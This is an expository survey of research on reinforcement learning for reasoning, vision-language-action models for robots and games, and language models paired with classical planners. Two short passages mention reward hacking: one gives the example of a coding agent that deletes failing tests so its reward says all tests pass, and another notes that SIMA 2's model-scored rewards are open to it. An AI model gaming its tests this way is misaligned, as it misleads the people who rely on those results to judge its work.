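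Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Given enough attempts, a smaller base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

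A model given a thousand tries at a numerical answer may reach it by luck. The researchers read the base model's correct solutions to the hardest competition problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The crossover also appeared in programming, where guessing rarely produces code that passes all the tests. They also claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model, but the evidence for this is weaker. It rests partly on the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's answers, which they measured for only two problems.

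They also trained a 7-billion-weight model for longer, on 2,000 maths problems. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. The model was increasingly learning those 2,000 training problems specifically, so this is weak evidence about the effect of longer training on more varied material. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture that included maths, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had never solved in many attempts, and it tended to gain most where the starting model was weakest.

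### Where the gain sits in the text

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the words that account for the difference between a base model and its RL-trained version. They ran the two models, each with 4 billion parameters, side by side on 120 competition problems. The base model generated the text, but wherever the RL model ranked a different next token first, the program used that token instead.

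The borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the text but raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL model alone. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the RL model does, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. Most of the gain came from later token choices, and inserting reflective words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce it.

The base model could write the other 96% itself, which seems to support the view that RL adds little. But each borrowed token affects everything after it, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. The experiment also provides evidence against the simplest version of that view, in which RL just makes a model favor the answers it already found most probable. Zhang and colleagues applied that kind of sharpening directly, without training, and found no consistent gain on the competition problems.

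The mixture kept more of the base model's variety. At 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. RL training had therefore reduced the model's range. Combining the two models preserved some of that lost range but required running both for every token.

### Teaching a model to combine skills

Yue and colleagues tested models on subjects that pretraining covers heavily, so it was impossible to tell exactly which skills the base models already had. To avoid this problem, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on what each function does on its own. After that, the prompts identified the functions only by name.

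A Level 2 problem nests two functions, a Level 3 problem nests three, and so on. For example, if the first function reverses a string and the second doubles each letter, "abc" becomes "cba" and then "ccbbaa". The researchers used one set of functions for RL and a separate set for the tests, so memorising particular combinations could not help.

RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper combinations. When training included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to about 15% at Level 4, although training included no problems at those depths. At Level 5, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

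The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, using 95, 14 and 18 to make 99: 95 + 18 − 14). None of the models had RL training on Countdown. A model that knew the basics of the game scored about 17% on three-number problems. RL on nested string functions raised this to 35%, while RL on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had the nested-function training but didn't know the basics failed completely. If a model with neither would also score zero, the interaction effect is about +18 points, meaning that the whole gain from the nested-function training depended on knowing the basics.

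How much of this is new is debatable. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-Training Induce Skill Composition?*, point out that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems, and a Level 4 string problem is a longer version of a Level 2 one. Before RL, more than half of the model's failures at Level 3 came from ignoring the nesting completely. The first round of training, on about 116,000 examples of single functions, may have created that habit, in which case RL was partly undoing it. This explains the Countdown result less well, because Countdown has no nested functions to ignore.

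Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, raise another objection. Llama's pretraining text is full of nested operations, so RL may have brought out a general pattern that was already there. They therefore trained a small model from scratch on an invented system of rewriting rules, so that they knew everything it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The pretraining examples applied one rule at a time. RL then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens, and solving the harder problems one rule at a time would exceed that limit.

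On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had started using shortcuts that merge several rules, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter run would have missed most of the change.

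The researchers then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the over-length problems even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also used a shortcut that was neither demonstrated nor required in training, replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. It applied this shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

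The length limit partly explains the results of these experiments. With more room, the starting models might have solved many of the problems one step at a time, so the experiments are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning produced a new method than that it expanded the range of problems the models can solve.

### Why imitation of correct answers falls short

Both groups compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate only its own correct answers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, rejection fine-tuning produced almost no improvement at Level 3. In the rewriting experiment, it improved the model faster than RL at first, but the gains then levelled off and the model kept taking many invalid shortcuts.

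Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO uses failures. GRPO makes a feature of the text more likely if it appears in a larger share of a group's successes than of its failures, and less likely if it appears in a smaller share. Suppose an invalid step appears in two of four successes and three of four failures. GRPO makes the step less likely, while rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and copies the step from the two successes.

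### When RL can assemble the parts

*OMEGA* and *Select and Improve* give less encouraging results. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models strong at separate maths skills, but they almost always failed when a problem needed two skills together, and their accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. Training on separate skills also failed in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combining them.

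*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues, as the paper acknowledges. Its model was trained with RL on chains of three to five algebra problems, which rewarded combining skills, but it improved only if earlier training had included some two-part chains.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation that covers both. The outcome depends on whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution during training, because otherwise there is no reward to learn from. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string and adding three to its first digit. The table shows the percentage of mixed problems that two small models solved at the first attempt.

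| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B before RL | Qwen3-1.7B after RL | Gemma-3-1B before RL | Gemma-3-1B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| The same, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 97.9 |
| The same, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 98.9 |

In the top row, both models carried out each operation almost perfectly but never combined the operations correctly on the test problems. RL improved Gemma a lot but didn't improve Qwen. Qu then checked the training problems and found that Gemma, before RL, had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. These few chance successes were apparently enough for learning to start.

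For Qwen, RL alone added nothing and 100 mixed examples alone added 6.4 points, but together they added 45.2, an interaction of 38.8 points. RL added fewer points after 300 examples than after 100 (24 compared with 39) because of a ceiling effect. In log-odds, the gain from RL was larger after 300 examples (3.3 compared with 2.5).

RL could not teach models an operation they lacked. Models that had learned only to rotate the string scored zero before and after RL. Given 300 mixed examples, such models learned to use the missing operation inside combinations, and RL then raised their scores to between 17% and 40%. But before RL they failed almost every time when asked for that operation by itself, so their skill depended on the combinations in which they had learned it.

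### What would count as a new ability

A useful standard for what counts as a new skill has to set a realistic number of attempts, k. It can't require that the base model have no chance of producing a solution, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would succeed if k were astronomically large.

Better use of old skills can also look like a new skill. Suppose a solution needs ten correct decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.3. It gets all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would nearly always fail to produce the solution. If RL raises each probability to 0.95, the model succeeds about 60% of the time, even though the base model could already make each of the ten decisions.

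A reasonable test for a new skill has three parts. The base model should fail in a large fixed number of attempts, even with a good prompt and enough room to write. The trained model should succeed in a few attempts by valid reasoning, and it should keep succeeding when the components of the problem change. Yuan and colleagues' string experiment comes closest to meeting this test, since the trained model's advantage lasted to 1,024 attempts and extended to functions left out of RL training.

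By this standard, the two sets of measurements don't conflict. Yue and colleagues' base model could already solve 69% of the new maths problems within 256 attempts, and 96% on an easier benchmark, so RL could improve it mainly by making existing skills more reliable. Yuan and colleagues instead chose problems that their starting model almost always failed. The string and circuit experiments are counterexamples, at any practical number of attempts, to Yue and colleagues' general conclusion that the base model sets the limit of what its RL-trained version can do. But these tasks are artificial, and all the controlled experiments here used models with at most 32 billion weights, far below the scale of RL at the leading laboratories.

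### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL, expect RL to do much more than raise exam scores. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human text is running out as a source of progress and cannot contain discoveries that people haven't made. They think agents should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results in the world rather than on a person's opinion of an answer. Their example is game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying human games.

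The main reply is that learning from experience requires a starting point. A Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000. An untrained model choosing tokens at random would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to an interview with Sutton by arguing that animals don't start from nothing either, since a zebra can run soon after birth, and that pretraining is a crude substitute for what evolution gave the zebra.

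Yue and colleagues argue that this starting point both helps and limits the model. Pretraining makes rewards reachable, but it also keeps the model close to what it would have written anyway, because most departures from it are nonsense and earn no reward. Like Silver and Sutton, they see longer interaction with an environment as a possible way past this limit. In most of the maths training described here, the model gets feedback only once, at the end, on whether its answer was right. An agent that runs an experiment or a piece of code can use the results to find its mistake and try again, and may reach a first success that it would not have found in a single attempt.

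The other difficulty is designing rewards, because few results are as easy to score as arithmetic. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, list reward hacking among the persistent problems of RL. In reward hacking, a model exploits a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent rewarded when all tests pass can delete the tests that fail, and a longer stretch of experience gives it more chances to discover this loophole.

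## Models that join vision, language and action

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns images and an instruction into commands for a robot or a game character. Developers usually start with a language model that has an image encoder, then train it further on recordings of people operating the robot or playing the game.

Such recordings are expensive and cover few situations, while the internet has plenty of text and pictures. Developers therefore hope for positive transfer, which means that training on several kinds of data together gives a better result on a task than training on that task's own data alone. If f is the score on the task, the transfer is

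T = f(all the data) − f(the task's own data)

This ablates the training data rather than the system's parts. If T is zero, a network that can chat, caption photographs and stack blocks is no better than a set of specialist networks. T can also be negative, for example when unrelated data takes up capacity that the task needed.

### From pixels and joints to tokens

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a model that uses one numbered vocabulary for text and movements. Pieces of text are numbered 0 to 31,999. Movement commands, such as the torque on a joint, vary continuously, so the researchers scaled each value to between −1 and 1, divided that range into 1,024 bins and numbered the bins 32,000 to 33,023. Gato can then predict the next torque in the same way as the next word. The researchers cut pictures into 16-by-16-pixel squares, and a small network turns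 each square into a vector.

Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, added images to an existing language model, Google's PaLM. A language model first replaces each token w with a vector γ(w). The researchers trained an encoder φ that turns an image O into several vectors of the same length, which sit among the word vectors:

xᵢ = γ(wᵢ) for a piece of text, or φ(O)ᵢ for a piece of an image

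PaLM-E's input could include a picture in the middle of a sentence, but its output was only text. It wrote steps such as finding a sponge and picking it up, and separate control networks moved the robot.

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write the movements too. Each command has eight whole numbers: one to signal the end of the task, three to move the robot's hand, three to rotate it and one for the gripper. Apart from the end signal, each number picks one of 256 equal bins of its range. If the hand can move up to 10 cm in either direction along an axis, each bin is 0.78 mm wide. A move of 3 cm forward falls in bin 166, so the model writes "166" and software moves the hand about 3 cm. The model then receives a new camera picture and writes the next eight numbers. The largest version, with 55 billion weights, could do this only one to three times a second.

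### Early evidence of transfer

Gato learned 604 tasks with one set of 1.2 billion weights, but training on the other tasks made it worse at Atari games. It reached the average human score in 23 games, while a specialist of the same size, trained only on Atari, beat that score in 44. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small enough to control a real robot in real time, and they suggest that a larger model might match the specialist.

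"A Generalist Agent", the paper that introduced Gato, also reports tests on four tasks left out of pretraining, using smaller versions of Gato trained on a few demonstrations of each. Pretraining on all the other data worked best for swinging up a pole and for a robot assembly task. Pretraining on only text and images made the assembly results worse, but it helped in a simulated 3D world with natural-looking scenery. On Atari boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than all the pretrained ones. Transfer seems to have depended on how closely the new task resembled the pretraining data.

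Gato's most impressive result was in stacking a blue block on a green one. After 500 demonstrations, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But Gato's pretraining had included about 15,000 recordings of the same kind of robot stacking red blocks on blue ones, and its later training also included simulated examples of the new task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training on captions or Atari games helped.

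PaLM-E provided stronger evidence. The table shows success rates (in percent) on two planning tasks with blocks. The model had only 320 training examples for each task, and PaLM's weights stayed fixed throughout.

| Image encoder and training data | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder, this robot's data only | 30.6 | 32.9 |
| Standard encoder, full mixture | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| Encoder that separates objects, no large-scale data | 82.5 | 76.2 |

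Transfer added more than 40 points on both tasks, although less than 9% of the training mixture came from robots. This gain is less remarkable given the third row, where an encoder designed to divide a scene into objects did at least as well without the extra data. The mixture may have mostly compensated for an encoder that was poor at telling objects apart. Driess and colleagues found no transfer in one test of detecting failed actions, where the score was 0.91 with either kind of training. Training also reduced the model's performance at generating text, by 87.3% in the smallest version and 3.9% in the largest.

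RT-2 showed most clearly what a model learns from robot recordings and from web data. Its recordings came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. Brohan and colleagues found that it could put an object next to a particular number or icon, which no recording had shown. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it could also choose a rock as an improvised hammer. This required both the movements for picking things up from the recordings and the facts about rocks and hammers from the web data. Its physical skills were still limited to those in the recordings.

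### A planner and an actor

In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind divided the work between two models. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, handles the conversation, looks things up, plans the steps and checks when each is finished. An action model carries out the steps, outputting movements as continuous numbers instead of text. If someone asks the robot to pack for London, the reasoning model can check the weather forecast and instruct the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model breaks this into movements of a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe.

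The team then tested the action model without the reasoning model. On eight long tasks, the action model alone made at most 44% progress on average, even though it could write out some reasoning of its own. The two models together often scored near 80%. This gap overstates the value of better reasoning, because at least three of the tasks required a web search, and removing the reasoning model also removed the search tool.

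In a fairer comparison, the two-model design stayed the same, but the planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The table shows how often and why steps failed.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash plans | ER 1.5 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Misjudging when a step is finished | 6% | 4% |
| Action model can't complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

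Planning accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement. The same action model also failed less often with the better planner, perhaps because it received clearer instructions. A planner cannot move anything by itself, so the pair has an ability that neither part has, but only in the weak sense that a car can do what its parts cannot. It is more informative that a specialised planner had half as many failures as a general one.

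General models have since improved, but by April 2026 they hadn't made the specialised planner redundant. That month Google DeepMind (2026) released ER 1.6 and reported that it did significantly better than both ER 1.5 and the newer general model Gemini 3.0 Flash. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu describe its successor, released in July, as a planner that can pass movements to any action model, so engineers can replace the planner or the action model separately.

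The action model released with it controls a humanoid robot's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives the example of a robot that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. The robot can also tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand. The planner now handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and can coordinate different kinds of robot. Parada's announcement includes no ablations, so the 2025 experiment is still better evidence of what the planner adds.

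### From one body to another

Robots differ in their arms, joints and cameras, so for years a skill learned on one was of little use to another. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes one action model trained on data from three robots: ALOHA and Franka, which each have two arms on a fixed base, and Apollo, a humanoid. The researchers tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly, and the model trained on all three did much better.

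The amount of transfer depended on how much data a robot already had. Apollo, which had little, benefited the most from the other robots' recordings. Extra recordings did little for ALOHA, which already had a lot of data, until the team added a training method designed to find what the robots' movements have in common. The combined model also did better than its predecessors on twelve tasks with new instructions, objects and starting positions, but its dexterity was no better than the previous generation's.

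Recordings of people are more plentiful than recordings of robots. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes experiments that added videos of people doing tasks to a robot's training. The videos helped only if earlier training had covered enough different scenes, tasks and robots. With enough variety, they nearly doubled performance in settings that appeared only in the human videos. The researchers think varied training leads the model to represent human hands and robot grippers in a similar way.

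A new robot still needs some data of its own. Parada reports that a smaller 2026 model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

### The same approach in video games

In *SIMA 2* (2025), another Google DeepMind team trained a small Gemini model to play 3D games. The agent receives only the screen image and an instruction, and it writes text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. Most of its training data was recorded human play. The team added some examples in which a larger Gemini model had written suitable reasoning and dialogue, then used RL on tasks that a program could check.

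SIMA 2's predecessor, SIMA 1, learned from recorded play without a pretrained language model and succeeded about half as often as SIMA 2 in familiar games. Gemini without any game training succeeded 3.2% of the time, and a larger Gemini 7.0%. If a system with neither game training nor a pretrained language model would score zero, the interaction effect is half of SIMA 2's success rate minus about three points. That is a large positive interaction, but other differences between the two systems' training, including an extra game for SIMA 2, may account for some of it.

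SIMA 2's advantage over SIMA 1 carried over to games left out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least one task in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. The internet has a lot of writing about Minecraft, which makes it a favorable case but also a good test of whether written knowledge can guide action. SIMA 2 also led by more than 10 points in ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024. It followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although its game training used only English instructions.

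The team also tested people who had never played these games. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. The researchers caution against comparing these scores directly with SIMA 2's, because people tended to run out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly. The team had to use first attempts because people stopped being beginners after two or three tasks. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, how quickly each learns is the more important comparison, and SIMA 2 needed further training to improve.

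SIMA 2 could learn without new human demonstrations. In the game ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched videos of SIMA 2's attempts and scored them from 0 to 100. After several rounds of training on these scored attempts, SIMA 2 passed the success threshold of 50 across a fixed set of tasks. But because the rewards come from another model's scores, the method is open to reward hacking.

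Learning to play weakened some of the model's other abilities. Its scores fell relative to the original Gemini model by about 15% on competition maths, 20% on graduate-level science and 8% on coding. The *SIMA 2* paper describes these losses as modest, but the drop in science is large. Dividing the work between two models is one way around the problem. The researchers had a larger, unaltered Gemini model watch the game and send SIMA 2 instructions, and the two models together built a campfire from a diagram. The paper gives no success rates for this arrangement.

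In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) still presented SIMA 2 in *From Atari to EVE Online* as DeepMind's current game agent. The company's next test environment is an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game whose shared world has developed continuously since 2003. Its researchers chose the game to study continual learning, memory, and planning over weeks or years.

### Spiegel's objection

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argued in 2025 that joining modalities will not produce human-level general intelligence any time soon. His essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, starts from the limits of text, since people can play Othello entirely with pen and paper but cannot sweep a floor that way. He suspects that language models learn rules about words, whereas people rely on knowledge of things. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple"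 because they know fridges are bigger than apples. A model could reject it by learning which nouns can come before and after "is in", without representing size.

Spiegel thinks adding images and actions doesn't solve this problem. The encoders and decoders for each modality share a space of vectors, but a vector's meaning depends on the decoder that processes it and so may not be consistent across modalities. He also points out that these models learn concepts people have already formed, whereas people can form new ones from a few examples. He would prefer a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, handling objects and moving around.

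Some of the results support Spiegel. Gemini's extensive training on text and images gave it almost no ability to play the games, and web data didn't teach RT-2 any new movements. But instructions in Chinese guided a game character trained in English, and videos of human hands helped a robot with grippers, which should not happen if meanings were badly inconsistent across modalities. RT-2 and SIMA 2 also produce words and movements through the same output, which is part of what Spiegel recommends. His point about new concepts is harder to answer, because the transfer tests mostly involve familiar kinds of objects and actions in new combinations.

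### Learning from video

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also thinks language is the wrong foundation. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that machines should learn a world model, a representation of an environment that predicts what each action will do, largely by watching. He argues that it should predict an abstract description of the next scene, not every pixel. An encoder s describes the current scene x and the next scene y, and a predictor P estimates the second description from the first and the action a. Training reduces the distance

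‖P(s(x), a) − s(y)‖

When a car approaches a junction, for example, the encoder's description of the scene can include the car's path and omit the movement of leaves on the trees, which nobody could predict. Training must also prevent the encoder from giving every scene the same description, because the predictions would then be perfectly accurate but useless. To plan, the system tries out actions in the predictor and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

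LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. So a system can learn enough about movement from video without language to be useful. However, its goals were given as pictures, and it could not work out what someone should pack for a trip to London.

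DeepMind's Genie 3 generates the actual images of a world, an approach LeCun considers wasteful, and responds to a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* tested its agent in realistic landscapes and streets generated by Genie 3. The agent could find its way to places named in its instructions, although it had trained only in games and research simulations. *SIMA 2* gives examples rather than success rates, and the agent mostly walked around, so this is weak evidence about handling objects. The agent also used Genie 3 only as a place to act, not to predict the results of its own actions.

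World action models combine the prediction of future scenes with the choice of actions. *EgoStudy* (2026) examines how adding first-person video affects the training of both these models and ordinary VLAs. Another 2026 paper, *Fast-WAM*, asks in its title whether world action models need to predict future scenes when they act. If they don't, predicting video would be useful mainly for training the network, and engineers could leave out the prediction step when the robot is at work.

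## Language models with planners and plan checkers

Robot planners such as Gemini Robotics-ER write their steps in ordinary language, and often nobody knows whether a plan works until the robot tries it. In classical planning, an older branch of AI, a program can check a whole plan before anything moves, provided someone has described the world exactly. This automatic checking makes classical planning a good test of language models.

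### A problem with three blocks

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. A state is the set of facts that are currently true. Suppose block C is on block A, and block B stands alone:

on(C, A), on-table(A), on-table(B), clear(C), clear(B), hand-empty

"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Unstacking C from A requires on(C, A), clear(C) and hand-empty. It deletes those three facts and adds holding(C) and clear(A). In general, an action a is allowed in state s if s contains all of its preconditions, and the next state is

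s′ = (s without the facts a deletes) plus the facts a adds

The other actions are picking up a clear block from the table, putting down a held block, and stacking a held block on a clear block.

The goal here is on(A, B) and on(B, C), a tower with A at the top. A plan is valid if every action is allowed when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. The shortest valid plan has six steps:

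1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Even with three blocks, a planner has to consider how the two halves of the goal affect each other. Putting B on C first takes only two steps, and the widely used plan checker VAL would accept both, updating the state after each. If the next step were to pick up A, VAL would reject it because C is still on top of A, so clear(A) is not in the state. Putting A on B first also fails, because B then can't move without undoing that work.

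Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file contains the rules, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner such as Fast Downward reads both files and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Many classical planners are sound (every plan they return is valid) and complete (they find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory).

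### Three ways to use the model

The simplest arrangement gives the language model the rules and the problem, and the model writes the plan by itself.

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used the model as a translator instead. A human expert writes the domain file once. GPT-4 then turns each problem from English into a problem file, the planner Fast Downward finds the plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English. The robot's designers decide when to call the planner. The researchers tested GPT-4 with and without the planner, and with and without one worked example in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of 20 Blocksworld problems solved.

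| | No worked example | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 20 | 30 |
| GPT-4 with the planner | 0 | 90 |

The interaction between the planner and the example is +80 points, because the planner is useless until the model writes files the planner can read. In one attempt without an example, GPT-4 made up a predicate for the empty hand and left out the fact that a block was on the table. The remaining failures were also mostly translation errors. The system solved no problems in a floor-painting domain, where one of its errors was leaving the tiles disconnected from each other.

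Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, thinks translation is too small a role for the model. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues propose a loop in which the model generates a complete plan and outside critics check it. Some critics, such as VAL, enforce hard rules, while others judge style and may be language models. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, which may report only that the plan failed or list every error. The loop ends when all the critics that enforce hard rules accept a plan or the system runs out of attempts. With VAL as the critic, the model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds.

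This approach also suits problems that are hard to write in PDDL. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues applied it to scheduling in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). On a task of planning trips between cities, up to ten rounds of feedback raised GPT-4o's score from 3% to 40%. But they used the benchmark's own marking code as the critics, so the system could keep trying until an answer passed. A fair baseline would give GPT-4o the same number of attempts without telling it what was wrong.

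### PlanBench from GPT-4 to o1

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known planning test for language models. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. "Mystery Blocksworld" contains the same problems with misleading names; for example, picking up a block might be called "attack". The prompt still states all the rules. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, but a model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should solve fewer problems.

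*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that language models had made little progress at planning before OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The table shows the percentage of problems solved from plain-language prompts without worked examples.

| Solver | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63 | 0.8 |
| o1-preview | 98 | 53 |
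| Fast Downward | 100 | 100 |

With random strings for names, o1-preview's score fell to 37%. It scored 24% on 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

In a companion study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1-preview into the LLM-Modulo loop. Its score on the 110 longer problems rose from 24% to 98% within seven rounds, and the cost rose from $52 to $139. Extra attempts alone can't easily explain the whole gain. If every problem had the same 24% chance of success, seven independent attempts would solve about 85% of them (1 − 0.76⁷), and fewer if some problems were harder than others. The checker's feedback therefore probably helped. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes,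 the score rose from 13% to 44%. By the same calculation, seven independent attempts could solve up to 61% of the Sokoban problems, so retrying alone could account for that gain.

### Frontier models against classical planners

PlanBench problems are tiny for planning research. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and classical planners on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt, without tools. Each classical planner had 30 minutes on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again. They later added models from 2026. The table shows how many problems each solver got right. LAMA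 is a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu won the competition's track for finding any valid plan.

| Solver | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, for example by working out that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. Recognising a domain might have let it reuse solutions from its training data, but renaming did no more harm in the four domains it never recognised. It lost 7 of its 141 solved problems in those domains, compared with 7 of 104 in the four it recognised.

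Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. But the plans were not always efficient. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, even when part of the tower was already in place. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

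Models and planners were also good at different things. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but on problems about coordinating planetary rovers it solved only 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31. Running both on every problem and keeping whichever plan VAL accepted would solve at least 279 of the 360 problems, 34 more than Gemini alone, even though the two programs would not interact.

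Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners, which solve many of these problems within seconds on one core. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Language models can be faster on problems that are too large for search. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 of a set of large Blocksworld problems in about 102 seconds each, while Fast Downward solved 13 within its 300-second limit. The researchers chose these problems to strain classical planners, so the result is weak evidence about typical ones.

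Another way to reduce computation is to have the model write a planning program for a whole domain, which can then solve new problems without calling the model again. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) finds that such programs can compete with classical planners in easy domains.

### Whether the planner still helps

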